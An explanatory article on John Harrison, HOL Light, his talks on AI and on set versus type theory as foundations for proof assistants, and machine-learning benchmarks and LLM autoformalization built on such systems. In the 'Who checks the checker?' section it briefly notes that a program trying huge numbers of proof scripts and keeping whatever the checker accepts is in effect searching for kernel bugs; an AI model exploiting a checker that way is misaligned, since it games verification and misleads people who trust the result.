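# John Harrison's talks on machine learning, AI and the future of theorem proving

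## John Harrison, HOL Light and the talks

John Harrison is a computer scientist and the author of HOL Light, a proof assistant, or interactive theorem prover. A person or another program builds a mathematical proof in HOL Light, which checks it down to the smallest logical steps. Harrison used it at Intel to verify processor arithmetic and later at Amazon Web Services to verify cryptographic code. In talks to other researchers, he has also discussed what artificial intelligence can do for people who write formal proofs and which logical foundation proof software should have. The main candidates are set theory, the standard basis of mathematics, in which every object is a set, and type theory, in which every expression has a type such as "real number".

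Researchers have reason to listen to Harrison on both. The logician Harvey Friedman (2018), in *Harrison Advocates ZFC (tweaked)*, wrote that Harrison is by all accounts among the world's leading producers of formally verified proofs, and that he had often heard Harrison ranked first. Friedman was writing in support of Harrison's position on set theory, so he is not a neutral source. But Maggesi (2022), in *The HOL Light library of formalized mathematics*, describes HOL Light as mostly the work of one developer.

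### Chips, spheres and cryptography

Intel had reason to care about proof after its Pentium processor was found in 1994 to divide some numbers wrongly. In *Formal Verification using HOL Light*, Harrison (2005) put the cost of that bug at 500 million dollars and added that a similar one might cost more later, since manufacturers now bring new products to high-volume production much faster. Programs for floating-point arithmetic (the way computers approximate calculations with real numbers) are often short, but their correctness depends on number theory, analysis and the details of rounding. In *HOL Light*, an overview of the system, Harrison reports using it at Intel to verify algorithms for division, square roots and transcendental functions such as sines and logarithms.

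That work drew heavily on a library of theorems about the real numbers, which is just as useful in pure mathematics. In 1998 Thomas Hales, working with Samuel Ferguson, completed a proof of the Kepler conjecture, that no arrangement of identical balls fills space more densely than the cannonball stack. The proof consisted of 300 pages of mathematics and 40,000 lines of computer code. According to *Formalization of Mathematics for Fun and Profit* (Harrison, 2015), the referees deliberated for four years and then reported that they could not certify the proof and had no energy left to try. Hales responded with Flyspeck, a project to formalize the whole argument. His team finished it on 10 August 2014, largely in HOL Light, with one part in another proof assistant, Isabelle. Harrison himself has formalized other results, including the prime number theorem and Dirichlet's theorem.

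In *HOL Light from the foundations*, Harrison (2023) describes s2n-bignum, Amazon's open-source library of arithmetic on very large integers for cryptography. Every function in the library has a HOL Light proof of correctness. The proofs are about the machine code itself, the actual bytes of the compiled program, and they rerun automatically whenever someone proposes a change to the code.

### Proof assistants, automated provers and the kernel

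Unlike a proof assistant, an automated theorem prover takes a statement and some axioms from its user and searches for a whole proof by itself. It usually works in a simpler logic, most often first-order logic, in which a formula can refer to every number or every point. HOL Light's higher-order logic also allows formulas about every function and every set of points. Fully automatic search saves human labour, but the number of possible proofs grows so fast that a search may never prove a theorem of any depth.

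The two kinds of software overlap, because HOL Light contains automated provers that a user can call for a single step. One of Harrison's examples is the claim that the equation $x = f(g(x))$ has exactly one solution if and only if $y = g(f(y))$ does. The command `MESON_TAC`, which runs a first-order proof search, proves it without further guidance.

HOL Light's soundness, meaning that it proves nothing false, depends on a small part of the program called the kernel. This design comes from LCF, a prover that Robin Milner and his assistants built in Edinburgh in the 1970s. HOL Light is written in the language OCaml and represents a theorem as a piece of data with a special type, `thm`. OCaml's type checking ensures that only the kernel can create data of that type. A rule of inference is a function that returns a theorem. For instance, the rule `TRANS` takes the theorems $s = t$ and $t = u$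 and returns the theorem $s = u$.

The kernel has ten such primitive rules, three axioms and two principles for introducing definitions, all in 430 lines of code. The axioms are that an infinite collection exists, that functions are equal if they agree on every argument, and that an operator can choose an object with a given property whenever there is one. Even the ordinary vocabulary of logic is defined. For example, "$P$ holds for all $x$" abbreviates an equation between $P$ and the function that returns "true" for every argument.

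Hardly anyone works with these rules directly. Users call larger procedures, which call the rules, perhaps thousands of times. One of these procedures, `REAL_ARITH`, can prove without help that $|c-a| < e$ and $|b| \le d$ imply $|(a+b)-c| < d+e$. Harrison's code for it fills several dozen pages and could easily contain a bug. But a bug could not produce a false theorem, because `REAL_ARITH` can only make theorems through the kernel. The procedure would fail with an error or, at worst, return a true theorem other than the one the user wanted, which a simple check can catch.

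### A proof in three steps

Harrison (2017), in *What Has Artificial Intelligence Ever Done for Us?*, gave a small example of the efficient way to use such a system. The theorem is that the numbers from 1 to $n$ add up to $n(n+1)/2$. In HOL Light's notation it reads:

`nsum(1..n) (\i. i) = (n * (n + 1)) DIV 2`

Here `nsum` adds up the values of a function over a set, `\i. i` is the function that returns its argument unchanged, and `DIV` is whole-number division, which throws away any remainder. The proof fits on one line:

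`INDUCT_TAC THEN SIMP_TAC[NSUM_CLAUSES_NUMSEG] THEN ASM_ARITH_TAC`

Each of the three commands is a tactic, which either proves a goal or reduces it to simpler goals. `THEN` applies the next tactic to every goal the previous one leaves.

1. `INDUCT_TAC` sets up a proof by induction and so replaces the goal with two. The base case is the formula for $n = 0$, where there is nothing to add up. In the step case the formula for $n$ becomes an assumption, and the goal is the formula for $n+1$.
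2. `SIMP_TAC` simplifies both goals with the library theorem named in the brackets. By that theorem the sum from 1 to 0 is 0, and the sum from 1 to $n+1$ is the sum from 1 to $n$ plus a last term, $n+1$. The step case is now $(1 + \dots + n) + (n+1) = (n+1)(n+2)/2$.
3. `ASM_ARITH_TAC` finishes both goals by arithmetic, with the assumptions available to it (hence `ASM`). The base case is $0 = 0$. In the step case the assumption turns the sum in brackets into $n(n+1)/2$, and what remains is school algebra:

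$$\frac{n(n+1)}{2} + (n+1) = \frac{(n+1)(n+2)}{2}.$$

The human makes only two decisions, to use induction and to cite one particular theorem about sums. Choosing the right theorems from a large library is called premise selection, and Harrison singled it out in the same talk as a notable use of machine learning. *HOL Light Tutorial* (Harrison and Lee, 2025) goes through a close variant of the proof and then reuses its tactics unchanged for the sums of squares and of cubes. But Harrison warned his 2017 audience that it often takes a long time to break a harder theorem into pieces that the automation can handle.

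### Who checks the checker?

Mathematicians give some credit in advance to a proof by a respected colleague, but not to one by an unknown author or an AI system. Whether to accept such a proof depends on how far they can trust the machine that checked it. Harrison discussed this question in the 2015 talk, under the heading "Who checks the checker?"

Human checking, the standard of comparison, is not very good. Alfred Kempe published a proof of the four-colour theorem in 1879, and nobody pointed out the flaw in print for eleven years. J. E. Littlewood admitted that an argument he had published was wrong because a plus sign was missing. A book by Maurice Lecat has 130 pages of errors made by major mathematicians up to 1900, and Harrison supposed that a similar book today would fill many volumes.

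Harrison described two attitudes to bugs in proof software. On the "robust" view, bugs occur but rarely produce an apparent proof of a real result, and even the flakiest prover is far more reliable than most proofs by hand. Mistakes in stating the problem are more likely than mistakes in the prover, and worrying endlessly about foundations adds little. On the "hawkish" view, there has already been at least one false "proof" of a real result, and people who urge others to be formal should not build their own tools casually. This view also holds that there should be no reasonable doubt about whether a formal proof exists.

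Harrison's own work follows the hawks. He distinguished three ways a prover could fail: the logic might be inconsistent, its rules might be written down wrongly, or the code might not implement them. One project could deal with all three by defining the logic's intended meaning in terms of sets and then proving that the code applies only rules that are sound for that meaning. Harrison did this inside HOL Light for an approximation of its kernel that left out the definition principles. Ramana Kumar extended the work to those principles and to the actual code, and he built a version with Magnus Myreen and others that had a path to verified machine code.

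There is a limit to this, and it comes from logic. By a theorem of Tarski's, HOL cannot express its own semantics, and by Gödel's it cannot prove its own consistency unless it is in fact inconsistent. So the project proves two neighbouring statements:

$$\text{HOL} \vdash \text{Con}(\text{HOL} - \{\infty\}) \qquad\text{and}\qquad \text{HOL} + I \vdash \text{Con}(\text{HOL}).$$

HOL proves the consistency of HOL without its axiom of infinity, and HOL with an extra axiom $I$ proves the consistency of full HOL. These proofs offer nothing to someone who doubts HOL altogether, but they are very useful to someone worried about mistakes in the code. That person can now use Candle, a fully verified version of HOL Light that Abrahamsson, Myreen, Kumar and Sewell presented in 2022.

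A proof script written by a language model has to go through the same ten rules as one written by Harrison, so the author's reputation doesn't matter. The remaining questions are whether the kernel is sound and whether the theorem is the one people wanted.

Machine-written proofs strengthen the hawks' case about the kernel, because a program that tries huge numbers of scripts and keeps whatever the checker accepts is in effect looking for bugs. The robust view is that a bug is unlikely to affect the proof of a real theorem as long as nobody is looking for one.

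No kernel can check whether a theorem is the intended one. On the natural numbers, HOL Light defines $m - n$ as 0 whenever $m$ is at most $n$, so $(1 - 2) + 2 = 2$ is a theorem and $(m - n) + n = m$ is not. A reader who missed this convention could accept a valid proof of the wrong statement. `DIV` carries a similar risk, but it is harmless in the sum formula because $n(n+1)$ is always even.

### The talks

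Near the end of the 2015 talk Harrison listed machine learning among the possible uses of a large body of formal proofs. The talks most relevant to AI and to foundations came afterwards:

- **26 March 2017:** "What Has Artificial Intelligence Ever Done for Us? (Formalizers)", at AITP, a conference on AI and theorem proving, in Obergurgl, on what learning methods had done for formalizers and might yet do.
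- **2018:** "Let's make set theory great again!", at the next AITP, a case for set theory as the basis of proof assistants.
- **By March 2023:** "Formalization and Automated Reasoning: A Personal and Historical Perspective", which discusses the idea that the field should have started with proof assistants, according to a blog post of 28 March, *Harrison's "Formalization and Automated Reasoning" talk* (2023).
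- **From 21 September 2023:** "HOL Light from the foundations", summer-school lectures in three parts, on the system and how to use it.

### The Big Proof programme

The Isaac Newton Institute in Cambridge held a research programme called Big Proof from 26 June to 4 August 2017, between the two AITP talks. Its purpose, according to the institute's *Big proof* (2017), was to bring proof technology into mainstream mathematical practice. The organisers wanted practical foundations that drew on set theory, category theory and type theory, large libraries of formal mathematics, better inference engines, shared curation of formal knowledge, and tools for teaching. They also hoped to produce a concrete long-term research agenda. Hales announced the publication of the formal Kepler proof at the programme (Isaac Newton Institute, *Annual Report 2016-17*), and Josef Urban spoke on combining machine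 learning with automated reasoning. Harrison is not on the advance list of speakers for the July workshop in Jeremy Avigad's call for applications, and no title, abstract or recording of a talk by him at the programme has been found. A follow-up workshop in Edinburgh in May 2019 continued several of the same themes, including foundations and "scalable proof automation" (OpenDreamKit, 2019).

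## Set theory or type theory as the base for proof software

Harrison gave the talk "Let's make set theory great again!" on 27 March 2018 in Aussois, France. Most popular proof assistants, including his own HOL Light, are based on some form of type theory. He named only three substantial systems based on set theory: Metamath, Mizar (which adds a layer of types on top) and Isabelle/ZF, which is much less popular than its sibling Isabelle/HOL. Frerix and Koepke repeated his main argument in *Making Set Theory Great Again* (2019) at the following year's conference.

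### The trouble with types

Harrison granted that types have merits, but he complained that they force awkward choices, clutter proofs, handle subtypes badly and come with complicated rules. Simple type theory, the logic of HOL Light, has fairly easy rules, but he called systems of that kind the most inflexible.

Groups were one of his examples. A theorem about groups whose elements make up a whole type doesn't apply, as stated, to the even integers, which are only a subset of the type of integers. Stating the theorem for subsets from the start would avoid this, but then every statement would need an extra variable for the subset, and every proof would need extra steps to show that elements belong to it.

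Another example came from algebra, where mathematicians usually give a polynomial over a field $F$ a root that it lacks by sorting all polynomials over $F$ into classes and treating the classes as the new numbers. In set theory the new numbers are just more sets. But if $F$ is a type, a polynomial is a function into $F$ and a class is a set of such functions, so a single new root lies a couple of levels higher in the hierarchy of types. The algebraic closure, in which every polynomial has a root, can require infinitely many such steps. No type in HOL is infinitely many levels up, so the formalizer has to find another type that is large enough.

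### One theorem, written both ways

Simple type theory has no dependent types, which are types that vary with a value such as a number. It therefore has no type $\mathbb{R}^n$ for a variable $n$. Harrison (2011), in *The HOL Light formalization of Euclidean space*, explained his way round this. He represents a vector as a function from an index type `N` to the real numbers, and the number of elements in `N` is the dimension. The Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, for vectors of any dimension, then reads:

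`!x y:real^N. abs(x dot y) <= norm x * norm y`

In set theory it reads:

$$\forall n \in \mathbb{N}\;\; \forall x, y \in \mathbb{R}^n:\quad |x \cdot y| \le \|x\|\,\|y\|.$$

The HOL Light version is shorter, and a user gets the theorem for the plane by replacing `N` with a two-element type. But `N` stands for a type, not a number $n$, and a HOL formula cannot have "for every type" as one of its parts. A proof by induction on the dimension needs this, because its inductive step is "for every $n$, if the theorem holds for $n$, it holds for $n+1$". Such inductions are routine with sets but take some contrivance in HOL Light, although Harrison reported that they worked for the Heine–Borel theorem and Brouwer's fixed-point theorem.

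Types also help catch mistakes early. HOL Light rejects a product of two matrices whose sizes don't match before anyone tries to prove something about it. In plain set theory the same product is a legitimate expression, so the mistake may not show until a proof fails.

### Sets as machine code

Harrison proposed using ordinary set theory, ZFC or something close to it, with a few conventions for convenience. The typing $x : \mathbb{R}$ becomes the statement $x \in \mathbb{R}$. Some collections are too large to be sets, and for these he would use a predicate. For example, `ordinal(w)` would state that `w` is an ordinal (ordinals are numbers that extend counting past the finite).

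He compared this foundation to machine code, which few programmers write because compilers and libraries do it for them. Similarly, layers of software above the sets would do the theorem proving. One layer could check types to catch errors, encourage a disciplined style and make some inferences faster. Freek Wiedijk had shown that Mizar's type system could in principle work like this, though Mizar's developers had coded it separately.

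Harrison claimed only that, for automation, the foundations "don't help but also don't hinder". He said automated provers need not do worse with sets, since a layer of code can supply whatever a type system gives them, but he did not say they would do better. Success in a set-theoretic system therefore supports only his claim that sets don't hinder automation, and failure counts against that claim only if the sets caused it, rather than a small library or weak tools.

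He had been more favorable to types in the section *The choice of a foundational system* of his essay "Formalized Mathematics" (Harrison, 1996). There he accepted that mathematicians think in types, since nobody ordinarily regards a real number as a set of complex numbers. He found the types of HOL "often helpful and natural" for number theory and real analysis, though rather inflexible for abstract algebra. He called specious the common objection that the natural numbers are not a subset of the reals in simple type theory, because they aren't in the standard set-theoretic construction either. Of set theory he wrote, "There are no types to hinder us, but none to help us either." He still judged set theory the winner "at present", and expected simple abbreviations for membership to provide most of the convenience of types. In the 2018 talk he kept that verdict and spent more time on the drawbacks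 of types.

### Friedman, Paulson and Kubota

Friedman took the talk as support for ZFC with free logic, which allows terms that refer to nothing, such as $1/0$. A larger expression containing one, like $1/0 + 3$, is also undefined. Friedman was also open to urelements, which are objects that are not sets, so that the natural numbers could be basic objects. He suggested that software could translate between this approach and other ways of constructing the numbers. Alternatively, he suggested, Harrison could appoint a public committee of experienced formalizers to settle the details.

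Lawrence Paulson, who created Isabelle, answered Friedman a day later that Harrison was "(as always) firmly opposed to free logic". Paulson's reading seems better, since Harrison had asked for "fairly standard first-order logic" and free logic departs from that. According to Paulson, Harrison had instead suggested a workaround for partial functions. Paulson thought this unnecessary because a function in set theory can have any set as its domain, so $1/x$ is a function on the nonzero reals. He also saw no need for urelements. He argued that they might make the pair $(3, -1)$ slightly simpler to encode, but that nothing will simplify the encoding of $\pi$, and that users should treat defined objects as atomic anyway.

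Paulson thought a set-based prover mainly needed support for contextual information. Once a user has declared $n$ an integer and $x$ a real number, the software should work out which multiplication $n \cdot x$ means. Mizar had solved many such problems, but it was not clear to him how. Such support would do much the same job as Harrison's type-checking layer, and it is probably the hard part of the proposal. Paulson also doubted that anyone would pay for the work. Funders in many countries had supported dependent type theory for 35 years, and he expected work on set theory to be a spare-time exercise.

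Ken Kubota, who developed the type theory R0, agreed with Harrison that HOL is too inflexible and that richer type systems are too complicated. But Kubota regarded ZFC as a workaround with a rather arbitrary list of axioms, and preferred to let formulas quantify over types. In R0 every nonempty set counts as a type, so a general theorem about groups also covers a group on a subset. Kubota's worked example applies one elementary fact, that a group has only one identity element, to the two truth values under "exclusive or". The example answers the complaint about groups, but it is far too small to show how well R0 would work for a large library.

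### The case for dependent types

Lean and Rocq (formerly Coq) have dependent types, so their users can write $\mathbb{R}^n$ as a type and still treat $n$ as an ordinary number. They can then state Cauchy–Schwarz with an explicit $n$, as in the set version, and still get type checking, as in the HOL version.

In a talk on the underlying distinction, the type theorist Thorsten Altenkirch (2019) described $3 \in \mathbb{N}$ as a proposition, which needs a proof, and $3 : \mathbb{N}$ as a judgement, which the software settles when it reads the formula. He compared type theory to Haskell, a programming language that checks types before a program runs, and set theory to Python, which checks them only during the run. A long proof relies on a great many such small facts, and dependent types extend the automatic check to dimensions and matrix sizes. To match type theory here, Harrison's layer of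 code would have to find the same facts over sets about as reliably.

Dependent types have their own clutter, however. Paulson's 2026 talk *AI and Isabelle* gives the example of a type $T$ that depends on a number, where $T(n+1)$ and $T(1+n)$ are different types. The two numbers are provably equal, but the software does not apply that proof automatically when it compares types, so a user has to convert an object of one type before using it as the other. Paulson said that dependent types are discouraged in Mathlib, Lean's main library, for this reason.

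Paulson favours simple type theory. Paulson (2018) argued that it is sufficient for serious mathematics, supporting this with formal proofs in HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL of a theorem about stereographic projections (the standard way to map a sphere onto a plane). He now says that most mathematics, probably including Fermat's Last Theorem, fits into a tiny part of set theory roughly equivalent to simple type theory. If that is right, all three foundations are strong enough for most mathematics, and they differ in how much work it takes to write proofs in them.

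### Set theory in near-ordinary English

Frerix and Koepke repeated Harrison's slides to introduce Naproche-SAD, a proof checker based on first-order logic and set theory. Its users write in restricted English, and it passes the reasoning steps to an automated prover such as E. One of Frerix and Koepke's examples is the theorem in Walter Rudin's analysis textbook that, for any positive real $x$ and any real $y$, some multiple of $x$ exceeds $y$. The formal proof contains sentences like "Take a least upper bound α of X" and follows Rudin's printed proof almost line by line.

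That supports the view that sets suit the way mathematicians write, but it is weak evidence about scale. Frerix and Koepke described the original SAD program as a small system with small formalizations, and they were still planning linked libraries and correctness certificates. The example also introduces the real numbers by axioms, so it does not test how well the system handles objects built from sets.

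### One topology textbook, three systems

Urban (2026) supplied the missing evidence about scale in *130k Lines of Formal Topology in Two Weeks*. Between 22 December 2025 and 4 January 2026, a language model, mostly ChatGPT 5.2, translated a large part of James Munkres's textbook *Topology* into Megalodon, a little-known proof assistant for higher-order set theory. It wrote about 130,000 lines for about $100 in subscriptions. A script kept restarting the model with the same short instruction, and the proof checker reported its errors.

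The theorems look much as Harrison's proposal would suggest. Every variable is simply a set, and membership replaces typing. Part of the Tietze extension theorem, which says that the new function $g$ agrees with the old function $f$ on $A$, reads:

`forall x:set, x :e A -> apply_fun g x = apply_fun f x`

Here `:e` means "is an element of". Sets also add some clutter to the notation. Since $f$ is itself a set, the model has to write `apply_fun f x` where a HOL Light user writes `f x`.

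Bryant, Huerta y Munive and colleagues (2026), in *Munkres' General Topology Autoformalized in Isabelle/HOL*, repeated the experiment in simple type theory. They finished with 85,472 lines and 806 proved results after 24 active days. Kaliszyk's slides, *Proof Formalization with Strong Automation and LLMs* (2026), give lower figures of 78,277 lines and 693 results in 19 active days, which seem to come from an earlier stage.

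| | Megalodon | Isabelle/HOL |
|---|---|---|
| Foundation | Higher-order set theory | Simple type theory |
| Models | Mostly ChatGPT 5.2 | ChatGPT 5.2, then Claude Opus 4.6 |
| Starting library | Basic set theory and real numbers | Large library with much analysis |
| Link to automated provers | Sends goals out, brings no proofs back | Selects premises and brings proofs back |
| Exercises | Included | Mostly left out |
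| Length | About 130,000 lines | 85,472 lines |
| Time | About 14 days | 24 active days |
| Gaps left | Significant | None |

Almost every row differs, so we cannot determine from the totals what the foundation contributed. Proof lengths are just as hard to interpret. The main proof of the Tietze theorem takes 10,369 lines in Megalodon and 324 in Isabelle/HOL. But the Isabelle library already contained analysis that the model had to build in Megalodon, and the Isabelle version moved much of the argument into separate lemmas. The Isabelle section is 3,597 lines long with those lemmas included. Kaliszyk said that Megalodon's topology was also complete a few months later, and called such comparisons "really hard".

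The library seems to have mattered more than the foundation in proofs of Urysohn's metrization theorem. Paulson, with Claude, proved the theorem in Isabelle in 275 lines using the existing library. The model in the textbook experiment worked in the same logic but with its own definitions, and took 1,196 lines, more than four times as many. The set-theoretic proof in Megalodon has 2,174 lines, less than twice the length of the longer Isabelle proof.

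The model's definitions also provide evidence both for Harrison's complaint about inflexibility and for the safety that types provide. Isabelle's standard treatment allows only one topology for each type. Without being instructed to, the model avoided this restriction by describing a topological space as a set $X$ together with a collection of open sets, which is a set-theoretic approach inside a type theory. But it omitted the requirement that the open sets be subsets of $X$. Bryant and colleagues showed that the definition therefore accepts $\{1\}$ as an open set in a space whose only point is 0. The theorems are still correct because their assumptions make up for the omission, but the definition could mislead anyone who reuses it. In Isabelle's standard version, the space is a whole type, so this mistake is impossible.

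Mizar, which puts types over sets, is the existing system closest to Harrison's design. Kaliszyk described a test in which language models had to restore the proofs in an advanced Mizar article whose statements were fixed. After 100 rounds they had proved the first half, with proofs about twice as long as the human ones. Mizar's typing rules were among the main difficulties, which suggests that a type layer over sets can itself be an obstacle.

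Harrison has been working on the third version, in HOL Light, after Urban and another colleague, Lee, helped with the initial setup. According to Bryant and colleagues, it covers topology and a whole probability textbook. In February, Bernstein (2026) had already pointed out that Harrison's repository contained textbook proofs translated by a language model. Eight years after the talk, Harrison was using AI to extend a library in the kind of logic he had called the most inflexible. He had a large HOL Light library to build on but no comparable one in the system he had proposed.

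### Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean

The largest result so far is Claude's proof of Fermat's Last Theorem in Lean, which is based on dependent type theory. Claude produced the proof between 7 and 17 August 2026. Anthropic's *Formalizing Fermat’s Last Theorem in Lean* reports 29,511 theorems and about 13 million lines, of which some 2.5 million are generated boilerplate. Many copies of Claude worked in parallel, posting statements to a shared graph and usually checking that a statement was true before trying to prove it. People occasionally commented on priorities, but the only Lean they wrote was the one-line statement of the theorem. Two independent checkers confirmed the result.

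This shows that AI can handle mathematics of that depth in a dependent type theory. It doesn't show that dependent types were the reason it succeeded, because nobody made the same attempt in HOL or set theory. Claude also built on Mathlib and adapted 106 files from two earlier projects, one of them an effort at Imperial College London to formalize the same theorem. Lean's advantage in 2026 therefore comes at least partly from the accumulated work of its users, as one would expect from Paulson's remark about funding.

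AI might reduce that advantage. Chow (2026) asked Lean users in *Autoformalization using Megalodon* what they thought of Urban's result, and Auguste Poiroux speculated that language models might soon give a new proof assistant a library the size of Mathlib. Lua Viana Reis objected that a well-designed library does more than certify that statements are correct. The Fermat proof supports this objection, because Anthropic says that most of it is machine-written and that it is not yet in a form Mathlib would accept.

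### Moving proofs between foundations

If programs can translate proofs from one system to another, the choice of foundation becomes less permanent. Paulson has tried this with Claude. Claude needed hints to translate the proof of Feuerbach's theorem, a result about circles and triangles, from HOL Light to Isabelle/HOL, and the proof grew from 214 lines to nearly 1,500 before Paulson got it down to 900. Claude translated a theorem about fair games from Lean to Isabelle/HOL in hours with no help, though Paulson said he had no idea whether the result was correct.

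HOL Light and Isabelle/HOL have nearly the same logic, while Lean's is quite different. If the foundation were the main obstacle, the transfer from HOL Light to Isabelle/HOL should have been easier than the one from Lean. Paulson's explanation is that HOL Light proofs are longer and have less visible structure for the model to follow. Two theorems of different difficulty are weak evidence, but the results fit Harrison's view that the foundation itself does not hinder automation.

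*Reformalization of the Jordan Curve Theorem* (Guilloud, Gambhir and Chassot, 2026) describes transfers between systems that differ more, including one from Mizar's set theory to Lean and one from HOL Light to Lean. The theorem states that a closed curve in the plane that never crosses itself divides the plane into an inside and an outside. In 2018, Paulson had recommended that people formalize mathematics on the assumption that it will one day be moved to a new system.

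## HOL Light as training data and test for machine learning

In his 2017 talk, Harrison named three large collections of formal proofs that researchers had prepared for machine learning: the Mizar library, Isabelle's Archive of Formal Proofs, and HOL Light's Multivariate library together with Flyspeck. He called it "slightly paradoxical" that the data for training AI came from interactive rather than automated theorem proving. This is probably because users of a proof assistant keep their theorems to build on them later, while an automated prover can start each problem from scratch.

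The Multivariate library covers topology, analysis, geometry and measure theory in Euclidean space. Harrison and several colleagues built it over more than ten years, originally to support Flyspeck. By 2017 it had about 267,000 lines and over 16,000 theorems, some trivial and others as substantial as Brouwer's fixed-point theorem. Harrison found it interesting for AI both because it was large enough to be valuable training material, especially in combination with Flyspeck, and because it had plenty of room for improvement. Quite a few proofs were clumsy, and some theorems were less general than they could be. HOL(y)Hammer, a tool that uses machine learning to pick premises and passes the goal to automated provers, was already finding better proofs of some theorems.

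Proof data was also easy to extract from HOL Light. Every proof goes through the kernel, so a researcher can record them all by adding code there. The logic is simple enough to connect to automated provers, yet strong enough for most formal mathematics. Researchers at Google and the University of Innsbruck used HOL Light's proofs for two benchmarks, HolStep and HOList. Harrison had written HOL Light and, with others, its library, but he was not an author of either benchmark.

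### Judging single steps

*HolStep* (Kaliszyk, Chollet and Szegedy, 2017) sets a classification task in which a model has to decide whether a statement that came up during a proof was needed in the finished proof. Many aren't needed, because automatic procedures and people also derive facts that turn out not to help.

To extract the examples, Kaliszyk and colleagues recorded every kernel inference in the Multivariate library and the Kepler proof. From this record they worked out which intermediate statements each theorem depended on, and labelled the statements as used or unused. They kept only proofs with enough of both kinds. Each example also includes the conjecture, which is the theorem being proved, and a list of the earlier facts its proof relied on.

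The dataset has 2,013,046 training examples and 196,030 test examples from about 11,400 proofs. Exactly half are useful, so guessing gives an accuracy of 50%. The simplest baseline, logistic regression, reached 71%. It uses the symbols that occur in a statement but ignores their order. A convolutional network, which can pick up patterns in short runs of symbols, reached 83%. Adding a recurrent layer, which processes the symbols in sequence, did not improve accuracy further.

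None of the models did better when they were also given the conjecture. This is odd, since whether a statement is useful should depend on what one is trying to prove. The models had apparently learned what useful statements tend to look like in general. Kaliszyk and colleagues attributed the scores to simple pattern matching and said the models were not doing any logical reasoning.

A model could score perfectly on this task and still be unable to prove a theorem. It only sorts statements that something else has produced, and never chooses a tactic or puts steps together into a proof. A good classifier could speed up a prover's search, but its accuracy doesn't measure how many more theorems the prover would prove.

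### Proving whole theorems

Bansal, Loos and colleagues (2019), in *HOList*, made that same criticism of HolStep and built a benchmark that counts proofs. It connects a learning program to HOL Light, and they supplied a first such program, DeepHOL. The theorem that $x + 0 = x$ for every natural number $x$, an example that Bansal, Szegedy and colleagues (2019) give in *Learning to Reason in Large Theories without Imitation*, shows how the loop works:

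1. The theorem is the first goal. A neural network takes the goal's text as input.
2. The network ranks 41 tactics. A good choice here is `MATCH_MP_TAC`, which applies a known theorem whose conclusion fits the goal.
3. The network also scores every theorem that comes earlier in the library, and the program gives the tactic the ones with the highest scores. The premise needed here is `NAT_INDUCTION`, the principle of induction.
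4. HOL Light runs the tactic, which either fails or returns a list of subgoals. In this case there are two, the base case and the induction step. The program treats each subgoal as a new goal, and `ARITH_TAC` proves both.
5. Once no subgoals remain, a separate checker turns the proof into ordinary HOL Light code and runs it through the kernel.

The last step is necessary because HOList loads only a small core for the search and accepts the other theorems as given. Loading all the libraries can take 20 minutes, which is too long for thousands of searches running in parallel. The final check ensures that a bug in this arrangement cannot produce a false theorem.

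HOList contains 29,462 theorems: 2,320 basic ones, 10,519 from Flyspeck, and 16,623 in a part called "complex", which covers much the same subjects as the Multivariate library. Bansal and colleagues split the theorems 60:20:20 into training, validation and test sets. In the "complex" part this gives 10,214, 3,225 and 3,184 theorems. The published comparisons use the 3,225 validation theorems:

| Method | Theorems proved |
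|---|---|
| HOL Light's first-order prover alone | 6.1% |
| The same prover with learned premise selection | 9.2% |
| DeepHOL, imitating human proofs | 32.65% |
| DeepHOL, with reinforcement learning as well | 38.9% |
| Graph network, imitating human proofs | 49.95% |
| Graph network, reinforcement learning without human proofs | 56.3% |
| Graph network, reinforcement learning with human proofs | 59.9% |

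In reinforcement learning, the program repeatedly attempts the training theorems, and its successful proofs become new training examples. Before adding a proof, it removes any premises the proof did not need, so that the network does not learn to cite them.

The graph networks come from *Graph Representations for Higher-Order Logic and Theorem Proving* (Paliwal, Loos and colleagues, 2019). DeepHOL's network processed a formula as a string of symbols, whereas Paliwal and colleagues represented it as a graph that links each expression to its parts and merges identical parts into one node. A variable occurring three times, for example, becomes one node with three connections. Neighbouring nodes exchange information for up to 12 rounds. The improvement is partly due to the weakness of the earlier network, since a model that ignored the order of symbols already proved 37.98%. When Paliwal and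 colleagues gave all variables the same name, which leaves the mathematics unchanged, the result fell from 49.95% to 37.36%, so the network evidently relied on the naming habits of the people who wrote the library.

Learning is harder to start without human proofs. If the program can't prove anything new, it gets no new examples and stops improving, and a first version stalled at 7.0%. In the follow-up, Bansal and colleagues solved this by adding premises that shared symbols with the goal, giving more weight to rare symbols. Most were irrelevant, but tactics tolerate some irrelevant premises. When they added eight random theorems to successful calls of HOL Light's first-order prover, 87% still succeeded, but with 32 only 6% did.

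With this method the program proved 56.3% of the theorems, compared with 49.95% for pure imitation of human proofs. The fairer comparison is with the same kind of training plus human proofs, which reached 59.9%, because pure imitation needs no proof search during training, whereas a single run with search used more than 25 years of processor time. Adding human proofs raised the result by less than four percentage points. People had still supplied the theorems and ordered them so that each could build on the ones before.

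The proofs were also short, averaging 1.93 tactic steps for the best graph network in the imitation experiments. This may be partly because HOList left out tactics that take a formula as an argument. The program could cite any earlier theorem, but it could not propose its own intermediate claims or prove that a suitable number exists by naming one, as longer proofs often require.

### From HOL Light to Lean

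A language model doesn't have this restriction, because it writes the whole tactic as text, including any formulas. Yao (2026), in *Automating Formal Verification with Agent-Guided Tree Search*, traces this approach to OpenAI's GPT-f, which worked in Metamath, and to PACT, which brought it to Lean. A later toolkit, LeanDojo, extracts pairs of proof states and tactics from Mathlib, much as HOList did from HOL Light's libraries. According to Yao, LeanDojo is now the default environment for machine learning in Lean.

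Google DeepMind's AlphaProof combined a tactic-writing model with reinforcement learning and tree search. Together with a geometry program, it reached silver-medal level at the 2024 International Mathematical Olympiad. More recent systems often give a general-purpose model, such as Claude, access to Lean without special training.

Bansal and colleagues considered Lean for HOList in 2019 but chose HOL Light, partly because they knew of no comprehensive coverage of basic mathematics in Lean, Isabelle or HOL4 (another relative of HOL Light). They rejected Mizar because its style of proof made search difficult and its source code was not freely available. By 2025 Lean's library, Mathlib, had over two million lines. Yao attributes Lean's current position to that library, to the use of one language for both programs and proofs, and to tools that let other software inspect an unfinished proof. Researchers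 thus left HOL Light for a system with much the same advantages that had first attracted them to it, a large library and easy access from outside.

Even the HOL Light proofs behind Amazon's s2n-bignum library have attracted a Lean project. *Bignum-Lean* aims to port them to Lean 4.

### Proofs about machine code

Those s2n-bignum proofs are the basis of a newer HOL Light benchmark, this time with Harrison as a co-author. *s2n-bignum-bench* (Rao, Lee and colleagues, 2026) gives a model the formal statement of a theorem from the library, and the model must produce a proof script that HOL Light accepts.

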